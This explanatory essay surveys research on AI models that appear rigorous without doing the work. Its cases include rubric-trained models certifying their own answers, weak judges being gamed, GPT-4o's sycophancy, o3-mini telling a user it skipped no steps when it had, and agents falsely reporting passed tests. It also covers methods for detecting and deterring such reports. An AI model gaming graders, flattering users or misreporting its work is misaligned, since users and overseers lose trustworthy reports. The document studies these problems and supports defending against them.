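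According to the critics, Wen said that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, but the critics reply that those judges had other help. A reward model that reads an argument without the passage is in much the same position as a manager who reads a brief without the files. The original result may be a fair guide to training with graders who can't see the material, though it is a poor one for training with well-informed annotators.

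### Answers that certify themselves

In a more recent experiment, small models learned to state that their answers were good instead of giving good answers. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained the models to answer open-ended science questions. An AI judge marked each answer against a rubric, giving only a yes or no for each criterion, so the models were trained on an AI's approval rather than a person's.

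Wang and colleagues prepared the models for reinforcement learning in two ways, both using a larger "teacher" model that could see the rubric. One group of student models learned to reproduce complete answers that the teacher had written when told to maximise the score. The other group wrote their own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Both groups then went through reinforcement learning with the same judge.

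| Measure at step 600 | Prepared on complete answers | Prepared on next-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged for claims of correctness or of meeting the rubric | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Original score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Score after denying credit for such claims | 0.404 | 0.889 |

One task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. A model from the first group described a derivation without giving one, and wrote that its answer was "at least 7000 words long" and that "The response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave it full marks. The stated length was almost certainly false, because the judge could read only about 8,000 tokens, and 7,000 words normally take more than that. A model from the second group wrote out formulas and scored 0.648.

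These statements are as easy to produce as the careless inspector's signature. They concern the quality of an answer, whereas most of the overclaims in OverclaimBench concern the steps an agent took.

The contrast between the two groups is probably smaller than it looks in the table. Wang and colleagues used a keyword search to find suspicious responses and regraded only those. The search flagged only 1.7% of the second group's responses, so that group's score could hardly have changed. In a separate test on held-out questions, another AI judge graded every response and gave no credit for bare claims. The second method still scored higher, but only by 0.829 to 0.815 for the larger student model and 0.735 to 0.682 for the smaller one. Models prepared on complete answers also scored higher after reinforcement learning than before it, so reinforcement learning had improved the content too, at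 least in the versions tested, which may have come from a different stage of training.

### Why the starting model matters

Both groups trained with the same judge and rubrics, but only one learned to certify its own answers. A flawed reward alone is therefore not enough to produce a display of rigor.

Each training step used 4,096 responses. If a model certifies its own answers once in 100 responses, each step has about 41 examples to reinforce. If it does so once in a million, only two or three examples will appear in 600 steps. A small difference in how often models do this before training, too small to notice in ordinary testing, can therefore lead to a very large difference afterwards.

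Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's complete answers may have contained claims of compliance, which the student copied and the judge then rewarded. This is plausible, though their instructions to the teacher forbade any mention of the rubric. The two groups also differed in other ways; for example, the models prepared on complete answers wrote less varied responses. The comparison shows that preparation matters, but not which part of the preparation was responsible.

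Another run shows that when one display is removed, another may replace it. This time the teacher was told to write a complete answer, with no mention of maximising the score. After reinforcement learning, the student increasingly wrote outlines. Asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, it told the reader to "Provide a quantitative example" and discuss the effects on performance, but did neither itself, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a simple filter flagged 42.6% of the responses as outlines, and stricter grading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

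A judge that accepts empty claims also stops rewarding improvement. The training method compared eight answers to the same question and reinforced the better ones. By step 600 of the first run, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of questions. On those questions, the rubric score could not favour an answer that gave a real derivation over one that only claimed to.

### When the rubric rewards completeness

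A better judge would have refused credit for those claims. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested how much a better judge helps in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained the same model on medical and science questions with either a weak AI judge or a strong one. A panel of three even stronger models then checked the results against the same rubrics.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge, weighted by importance, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. The most common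 error was giving full credit for a two-part requirement when the answer met only one part.

Using a strong judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, panel members using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

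About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a safety disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% went to whether its statements were true or whether it avoided something undesirable. A model can meet criteria about content by adding text, including standard warnings that make the answer look careful. Auditors who look only for a signed risk assessment use the same kind of criterion.

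Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is a correlation and that their panel might share some of the judges' faults. They also ran each version of the training only once. But self-certifying answers had also appeared in earlier work. They cite He and others, who had seen models fool rubric judges by writing long evaluations of their own answers, and had proposed adding criteria against this.

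### Approval from users

The best-documented case of training on users' approval involves flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

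Approval also misled the people who decided whether to release the model. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. If a company trains a model to please users, testing whether users are pleased is unlikely to reveal the problem.

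The episode supports only a limited conclusion about rigor, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. Flattery also works differently from a false claim of diligence. A user who enjoys being agreed with gets what they wanted, at least for the moment, but a programmer who reads that all tests passed wants it to be true, and will probably rate the answer badly if the program crashes a minute later.

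User ratings could therefore discourage false claims that users notice before rating, while rewarding those they notice later or never. The GPT-4o case shows that training on approval can make a widely used product behave in ways its developer doesn't want, but it doesn't show that users reward displays of rigor. ICLR Blogposts' critique likewise distinguishes feedback from users from feedback from annotators, and accepts that misleading behaviour has occurred in practice with user feedback.

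### False claims by o3

Rewards may have affected what OpenAI's reasoning model o3 claims, although the cause is uncertain. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 answered 59% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 33%, while its predecessor o1 answered 47% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 16%. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both correct and incorrect, and said that it needed more research to understand why.

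This explanation is about claims of fact. It is less convincing for an agent's false claims about its own actions, because the agent can usually look up what it did.

Halstead and Westover give an example of such a claim from o3-mini, a smaller model in the same family. They asked it to follow a procedure for factoring numbers, and it failed to find the factors of 6,340,427, which are 1,861 and 3,407. In the summary of its reasoning, the model reaches an answer by rough checks, recognises that it has skipped steps against its instructions, and decides to tell the user that it skipped none. They chose this example because it was so blatant, but report that the same prompt often led the model to assure the user that it had skipped nothing.

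If a grader sees only the final text, a false assurance of this kind can't lower the score and may raise it. An automatic test of the answer gives the same reward with or without the assurance, so automatic tests alone would not directly teach a model to make such claims. The habit would have to come from some other reward or from the human writing the model learned from, and the tests would not remove it.

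Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* interprets the model's behaviour as a new type of over-optimization, in which training keeps raising a score after it has stopped tracking the intended goal. This interpretation may be right, but it does not come from an experiment.

### Whether models aim at the grader's approval

A model could display rigor because training rewarded the habit, or because it works out what its grader wants and supplies it. Output alone often can't show which. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model trying to satisfy its grader behaves identically to one pursuing the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

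Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them by changing what the model believes about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward some neutral feature of code, such as a compact way of writing a loop, while the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. They then calculated

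grader gap = share of outputs with the feature when the grader rewards it − share when the developer prefers it and the grader rewards the opposite.

If the first copy uses the compact loop in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between users, developers and other authorities changed comparatively little. The later version's honesty also depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool and then could not finish its task without it.

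The measure also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies were already known. One model's gap rose from 33 to 86 points after other researchers trained it to hack rewards.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks a grader wants. They don't show how often the released o3, which also had safety training, made false claims for this reason. A model can also learn to certify its own answers without having any concept of a grader, just as a coding model can learn to disable difficult tests because doing so has been rewarded.

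### Competing explanations

Reward hacking is the simplest training-based explanation for an agent falsely claiming to have checked its work. It fits the self-certifying science answers well, because the judge scored them highly and they became more common as training went on.

Goal misgeneralization can produce the same behaviour even if every reward in training was accurate. The model learns a goal that coincides with the intended one during training but not later. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right. Similarly, an agent might train only on collections of files small enough to review in full. "I reviewed every file" would then always be true and correctly rewarded, but the agent might keep writing it when given a collection too large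 to finish.

A broader hypothesis, apparent-success-seeking, is that a model has acquired a general tendency to make its work look successful, especially on tasks that are hard to check. The tendency could be a collection of habits that were rewarded in training, with no plan or conscious intention behind them. This would explain why agents that overclaim may also play down problems and stop early. The hypothesis is compatible with both reward hacking and goal misgeneralization, which describe how a model could have acquired the tendency. It is hard to refute, because almost any error that makes the work look better counts in its favour.

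Limited capability could lead an agent to overstate its checks even if it has no tendency to try to look good. It may lose track of which files it has opened, or not realise that its check was inadequate. It may also be imitating people, who often end a report by saying that they checked everything. Forgetting can't explain the o3-mini example, in which the model had recognised that it skipped steps. If confusion were the only cause, agents should also sometimes report gaps in reviews they had completed. Counting those errors too could help evaluators distinguish confusion from a tendency to look good.

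### An experiment to separate the explanations

No existing experiment compares all these explanations for an agent's reports about its own work. One could do so using file reviews, because a program can record which files the agent opened. Researchers would compare four copies of one model. The first would be rewarded by an AI judge that sees only the final report. The second would train on the same reviews, but the judge would also see the program's record of opened files. The third would train with this better-informed judge, but only on collections small enough for the agent to finish reviewing. The fourth would get no further training.

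All the copies would then review new collections under a time limit that made a full review impossible. Any claim of a full review would be false, so faster copies would have as many opportunities to overclaim as slower ones. Each copy would write its report twice, once as usual and once after receiving the list of files it had opened. The copies would also attempt an unrelated task, such as analysing data, where researchers could check their reports against a log.

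| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Overclaims increase if the judge saw only the report, but not if it also saw the list of files |
| Goal misgeneralization | Overclaims increase after training on small collections, even though the judge could check every claim |
| Apparent-success-seeking | Training with the report-only judge also leads to misleading reports on the unrelated task |
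| Limited capability | The copy without further training overclaims about as often, and the list of files removes most false claims |

More than one of these results could occur, and their sizes would then show how much each cause contributes. Researchers could also use Højmark and colleagues' method to test whether a copy was aiming at the grader's approval. They would teach one version of the copy that graders reward claims of completeness while users want gaps admitted, and teach another version the reverse.

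Researchers would also have to vary the starting model. They could first train half the copies on reports that end by declaring the review complete, and half on reports that list what the agent read. Otherwise, a developer might see a result like the 1.7% in the science experiment and conclude that a reward was safe, when the model had started without the habit. Researchers would also need to repeat each kind of training several times, because a rare claim that happens to appear early in one run may never appear in the next.

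## How evaluators can detect empty displays of diligence

The experiment proposed above depends on comparing an agent's report with a list of the files it opened. Evaluators can make the same comparison on ordinary work, without training anything. The comparison misses some kinds of empty display, but four other tests can find most of those.

### Comparing each claim with the transcript

The evaluator splits an agent's report into separate statements about what the agent did, finds the part of the transcript relevant to each one, and decides whether the statement is true. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" when its log contained only actions that read or searched files, and none that ran a test.

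Evaluators who find that a test or other check was done also need to confirm that it was done on the right thing. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases. It had run only earlier versions, all of which differed from the file it delivered.

Evaluators also need a rule for claims that the transcript neither supports nor contradicts. *AgentSWE* counts a report against the agent only if the records contradict it, while Yang and colleagues also count claims that go beyond what the records establish. The narrower rule produces fewer false accusations but misses vague claims. Neither rule settles every claim, and Yang and colleagues had to leave 56 of 395 claims disputed by users unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work.

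The checker can also look in the wrong place, as Lei and Lei (2026) did in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*. On a live platform, the coordinating agent (an account that one of them operates) had announced ten code fixes, and they looked for each one at its stated location. Four were not there, but two of those turned up in other files, a third was in a folder they had not searched, and they could not reproduce their negative result for the fourth. None of the ten is a clear case of an invented fix, so the study illustrates the method and its pitfalls but provides almost no evidence of how often agents make false claims.

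A transcript also can't reveal that a check was useless unless the reader thinks about what the check could have detected.

### Planting defects

Evaluators can hide faults for an agent to find. An agent that runs useless tests will probably miss them, even if its transcript is flawless. Like covert tests at airports, this method measures what a check achieves. It requires someone who knows the subject well enough to invent realistic faults, and who removes them afterwards.

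Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems review them. The errors in an earlier set had been too easy to find to distinguish the systems, so Litvak made these subtler, partly by deleting information. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. Together they found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. A test that planted only wrong statements would have made the systems look better than they were.

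Detection rates depend heavily on the type of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 found 80% of planted numerical errors but only 22% of planted citation errors.

A reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted defect, so evaluators also have to measure false alarms. Litvak did not measure them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes to measure how many an AI checker found, and separately examined all 316 possible mistakes the checker had flagged in 60 published papers. Evaluators can also mix in harmless changes. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) used 65 planted code defects and 69 changes without a defect. The pipeline's checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects. Its main reviewing agent had rejected 46 of them, and in 44 of those cases it cited the planted defect as the reason.

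A reviewer's stated reason matters because the reviewer can object to the right passage by luck. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether AI judges noticed answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. One judge appeared to catch 62% of these answers, and a second appeared to catch 76%. When a catch counted only if the judge gave the right reason, the rates fell to 33% and 24%. These lower rates are rough, because a human annotator agreed with the automatic scoring of reasons on only 35 of 50 replies.

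### Changing only the display

An evaluator can also write several reports on the same finished work and see whether the grade changes. *Gaming the Judge* did this by rewriting agents' reasoning. Yang and colleagues propose three reports: one that overstates the work, one that describes it faithfully and one that hedges too much. The grade for the work should stay the same, while a separate grade for the report should favour the faithful one. The hedged report is useful because a grader who only penalises false claims will reward agents for saying as little as possible.

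Some changes in the grade will be noise. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 repeatedly judge the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts, using the setting that should make its verdicts most repeatable. Individual verdicts still changed between identical runs. When Yorke told the judge to prioritize accuracy, the share of prompts with changed outcomes was 6.7 percentage points higher than in identical reruns, but the overall score barely moved because the changes largely cancelled out. An evaluator should therefore also regrade the unchanged version and compare grades case by case.

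It is also hard to change only the display. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested five types of edit meant to preserve meaning, and readers did not agree well enough on whether two of them did. About one in three competent readers thought that making a reference more precise changed what the sentence claimed.

If a confident tone raises the grade by ten points, this test shows that the grader has a weakness, but any particular agent that sounds confident may still have done the work.

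### Regrading without credit for unsupported claims

An evaluator can grade the work twice, the second time giving credit only where there is evidence other than the agent's own claims. The difference between the two grades is the credit given for unsupported claims. In the science-question experiment described earlier, regrading this way roughly halved the average score of the models that certified their own answers.

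*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) puts the rule in an AI grader's instructions: "Never award a criterion solely because the agent claimed it was done." The grader has to attach evidence to each decision, and the kind needed depends on the criterion. The text of the answer is enough if the rubric requires it to mention a side effect, but the grader has to look at the file if the rubric requires the agent to have changed one.

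A grader may find a serious fault and still score the work too high. The AI auditor in *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) correctly marked one type of planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but it did not lower the score as far as the rubric required. In 17 of the 23 research packages it audited, it also rounded the overall score up just enough to recommend acceptance. The paper suggests letting the AI list faults and using a fixed formula to turn the list into a grade.

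Regrading cannot detect a useless check if there is good evidence that it took place. It also penalises honest workers who did real work but kept no record of it.

### Repeating a random sample

An auditor with access to the original material and enough skill can independently redo a random sample of the finished work. Using a different method can expose both invented results and poor checks, but if the auditor just reruns the agent's tests, useless ones will pass again.

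The worker should not know in advance which items the auditor will choose. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies this principle to audits of whether developers understand the AI-written work they have approved. The auditors prepare without telling the developers, then hold the meeting soon enough to prevent cramming. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

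Evaluators can use one fault to find others. In *TestJack* (2026), an auditor examines a randomly chosen program that has passed a benchmark. If the auditor finds a fault, the system turns it into a new test and runs it on all the remaining programs. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes an AI model, added a deliberately non-random check to its audits. Every one to three days during training, the team rebuilt the three highest-scoring pieces of work from each training environment and examined what they actually did. This is sensible because work that exploits a flaw in the grading tends to score near the top.

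### What 30 clean repeats prove

Suppose an agent reports that it has completed checks on 200 invoices. An auditor repeats 30 of them, chosen at random, and finds no failure, meaning no invoice on which the agent's result was wrong. If the agent fails at rate p, the chance of 30 clean repeats is

(1 − p)³⁰.

If the true failure rate is 9.5%, an auditor has a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 30 independent trials. An auditor who sees none can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) gives a shortcut, the "rule of three": after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

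The bound is slightly tighter for these particular 200 invoices because the auditor has already cleared 30 of them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives the formula for a spot-check of a fixed number of items. With that formula, the upper bound here is 17 failures, or 8.5%. To be equally confident that there were no more than two failures, the auditor would have to repeat 126 of the 200 checks.

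A small sample with no failures can't rule out a high failure rate. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) lists several tasks on which an agent did no damage in eight runs, but the 95% interval for each task's damage rate still extends to 37%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a report of no failures means little unless it also states how many trials there were, how they were chosen and what counted as a failure.

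Planted defects add information because faults are rare in ordinary work. Suppose ten of the 200 invoices are faulty and the agent never raises a false alarm. Before the agent starts, the auditor also slips in 20 invoices with known errors.

| Faulty invoices the agent catches | Failures among the 200 | Chance that 30 repeats find none | Planted errors caught, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (it never looked) | 10 | 19% | 0 of 20 |
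| 60% | 4 | 52% | 12 of 20 |
| 90% | 1 | 85% | 18 of 20 |

An agent that approved every invoice without looking at it would still pass the auditor's 30 repeat checks almost one time in five. It would also miss all the planted errors, which would almost never happen with an agent that catches 60% of errors.

Evaluators can also use the planted errors to estimate how many real faults the agent missed. If it catches 18 of the 20 planted errors and reports nine real faults, there were probably about ten real faults, so it missed about one. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The random repeats don't depend on this assumption, which is a good reason to do both.

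### Matching the tests to the failures

The three ways for a sign to lose its value call for different tests.

| Test | Nobody did the check | The check could not find the fault | Someone chose the sign for its appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare claims with the transcript | Usually detects it | Misses it unless the reader examines the check itself | Misses it if the work in the transcript is real |
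| Plant defects | Detects it, because nobody reports the defects | Detects it, for the types of defect planted | Shows whether the measure works, whatever the motive |
| Change only the display | Shows whether the grader would be fooled | Shows whether a useless check earns credit, if the reports differ in that | Shows how much appearance is worth to the worker |
| Regrade without unsupported claims | Removes the credit | Misses it if there is evidence of the check | Removes credit for assertions, but not for elaborate real steps |
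| Repeat a random sample | Detects wrong results, but not a lucky guess | Detects it if the auditor uses a better method | Shows whether the work is right, whatever the motive |

A buyer with limited time should probably start by comparing the transcript with the report, which is quick, and then plant a few defects. Changing the display is more useful to someone who runs a grading system.

### Automated detectors

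Reading every transcript by hand is impractical, so researchers have tried to automate the comparison between reports and transcripts. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on the model GPT-6 Astra. It breaks a report into claims, compares each with the earlier transcript, and gives a verdict with supporting evidence. Its instructions draw on the team's categories of false claims. As a baseline, the team gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

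Yang and colleagues ran both on 419 reports from real programming sessions and could score 2,356 claims.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score for unfaithful claims and another for faithful ones, then averages the two. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the list had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected this false claim, which the baseline missed.

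A detector that finds 87% of false claims is good enough to direct a reviewer's attention, but it does not replace the reviewer, because it misses about one false claim in eight. Yang and colleagues also warn that the human labels and the detector may share errors.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. In tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service, agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs, and 616 of the failures (36%) were false successes. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That fits the idea that independent checks prevent false claims, though the telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

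In AppWorld, a set of tasks involving apps for email, payments and shopping, older coding agents recorded a false success in 1,425 of 1,879 failures (76%). This count excludes failures in which the agent recorded no outcome, and agent designs that always record success. These percentages are shares of failures; as a share of all tau2-bench runs, false successes made up about 6%.

Advani's classifiers mainly count words and word pairs in a run, or commands for AppWorld, and learn which ones tend to accompany false success. They don't check whether a claim is true. On unfamiliar tau2-bench tasks they scored about 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No AI judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to take confident closing language as a sign of success, and removing the closing message helped only a little.

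| Runs flagged for human review | False successes found by the classifier | Found by the best AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% |

For the same amount of human review, the classifier therefore found roughly four to eight times as many false successes. But the published precision figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's sample were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's. Adjusting for this difference reduces the classifier's advantage to very roughly three to seven times. The 72% also fits the classifier's score on familiar tasks (0.94) better than its score on unfamiliar ones, so the classifier's lead is probably smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

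At the 10% level, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. Its score fell to about 0.69 or lower when it was moved between airline and retail tasks without retraining. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed about 20% to 25% of the verdicts of both classifiers and judges. The classifier is best used as a first filter, with evaluators then checking the flagged runs against the system's actual state.

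### Detecting the problem during training

A developer would like to know when a model in training starts to gain reward from display alone. This is hard to study because nobody knows the true quality of each answer or the date on which the problem began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known flaw to the grading. Their testbed, CHERRL, uses two AI judges. One grades an answer against a rubric, and the other only looks for a chosen feature:

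reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the answer has the feature.

The researchers track the two parts separately, so they can see when the reward rises while the rubric score stalls or falls. They trained a small model on instruction-following and health questions. Each run used one of four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a particular layout. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

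Self-praise is the feature closest to a display of diligence. In the health run, the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training. Self-praise also took hold late, at around step 460 in one run and 478 in the other, whereas the particular words took hold by about step 116. A developer who stopped a trial run at step 300 would have seen no problem. Wang and colleagues found that features spread sooner if they tended to accompany good answers early in training, perhaps because the model is then rewarded for both.

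They then built an AI agent to find when the shortcut began from the training log. It had access to the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus or the name of the feature. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the shortcut was, counted how often it occurred and narrowed down when it started. The best version found the problem in all six runs and was off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found all six with each of four models, but with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed three runs, probably because a single self-praising answer does not look unusual until someone compares it with earlier ones.

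These are encouraging results for a narrow problem. The judge in each run had one artificial flaw, while real judges have many at once. The comparison also covers only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

### When the tool's output is misleading

Evaluators who check a report against a transcript assume that the transcript is accurate. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. Its database held 4,772 documents for 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20, with the message "Found 20 document(s)". An agent that told the user there were 20 documents would have reported its tool's output faithfully and still been wrong. Another tool reported that it had searched the full text of a document when it had stopped after a million characters.

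Jeffries gave three AI models the same tool results with either the misleading wording or a corrected version. With the corrected wording, the share of answers with unsupported claims fell from 100% to 8% when the tool had overstated how much it searched, and from 62% to 0% when it had cut off a list. The correction barely helped when agents confused document numbers with scan numbers.

AI verifiers were no safer. When they judged prewritten false answers about search coverage, totals and estimated page numbers, they accepted all 90 with the misleading wording and rejected all 90 with the corrected wording. Jeffries then took 46 false answers that agents had written and varied both the question and the evidence.

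| Question to the verifier | Accepted with the tool output alone | Accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence support the answer? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

A verifier therefore needs information from outside the transcript and must use it to judge correctness. Jeffries chose cases from known faults in one system, so the rates don't show how common such faults are. But an audit of two popular open-source agent systems found a misleading tool message in each. Repeating a sample of the work with a different tool has a good chance of exposing this problem.

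### Persuasive write-ups and missing traces

An AI reviewer that sees only a polished write-up is in a similar position. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), AI auditors looked for serious flaws in research done by AI systems, such as reporting only the best of many results. With the paper alone, they did little better than chance. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports their accuracy as 53.7% with the paper and 81.5% with the records of the work. It also cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, and another in which changing only the rhetoric changed the reviewers' scores.

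Sometimes work leaves no record of how carefully it was done. A lawyer who reads a contract attentively leaves the same trace as one who only turns the pages. Planting defects is the best way to detect the difference where practical. For people, Bodkin and colleagues suggest another method, an oral examination in which developers explain their work without AI help. This tests whether they understand the work, but they might understand it well and still have skipped a check.

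### Models that recognise a test

Like some airport screeners, AI models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed recorded conversations to 12 models and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

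This measures what models can recognise when asked, not whether they behave differently as a result. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites work on open-weight models in which doing so had little effect on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

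More testing of the same kind may not help. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it suspects a test, further trials mostly reveal more about that strategy. Planted defects can trigger such a strategy if they look artificial. Repeating a random sample of ordinary work is much less likely to do so, because the agent finishes the work before the auditor chooses what to repeat.

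## Rewards and audits that make honest reports pay

Catching a false report does little to prevent the next one if the worker loses nothing by being caught. An AI agent that always claims to have done a full review will keep doing so as long as its training rewards the claim, even if evaluators later expose every false one.

### When an honest report scores better

Suppose a worker has left a job unfinished and can either admit it or report that the job is complete. Let A be the reward for admitting it and B the reward for a claim of completion that the assessor believes. Let d be the chance that the assessor detects a false claim, and P the penalty if that happens. On average, the honest report scores better if

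A > (1 − d) × B − d × P,

which is the same as d > (B − A) / (B + P).

Suppose a claim earns 10 points if the assessor believes it, an honest admission earns 5, and a false claim loses 10 if it is detected. If the assessor detects 20% of false claims, a false claim earns 8 − 2 = 6 points on average, which is more than an admission earns. At a detection rate of 30%, the average falls to 7 − 3 = 4 points, so admitting the truth is the better choice. The break-even detection rate is 25%.

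| Reward for admission | Penalty | Detection needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | over 50% |
| 5 | 10 | over 25% |
| 5 | 40 | over 10% |
| 8 | 0 | over 20% |
| 8 | 10 | over 10% |

Raising the reward for admission from 5 to 8 therefore helps as much as raising the penalty from 10 to 40. It also does less harm to honest workers, who are sometimes penalized because the assessor looked in the wrong place.

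The reward for admission can also be too high. If finishing the job earns a net 7 points after effort worth 3, a worker who gets 8 for admitting a gap does better by stopping early. With a penalty of 10 and a detection rate of 10%, the reward for admission would have to be more than 8 to make lying worse than admitting the gap, and less than 7 to make finishing worthwhile. At this penalty, no reward can meet both conditions unless the assessor detects more than 15% of false claims.

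Many people report honestly even when it costs them something, so the inequality matters more for models trained by reinforcement learning than for people.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on how people respond to these incentives took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit, for which an auditor visits three times and measures pollutants in the air and waste water. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who therefore had a reason to report what its managers wanted. The regulator could withdraw the certification of auditors who filed false reports, but it believed the audits were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

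*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports an experiment in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

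Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to repeat checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, a report of compliance was about 1.5 times as likely for a clean reading as for a dirty one under the old system, and about 7 times as likely under the new one.

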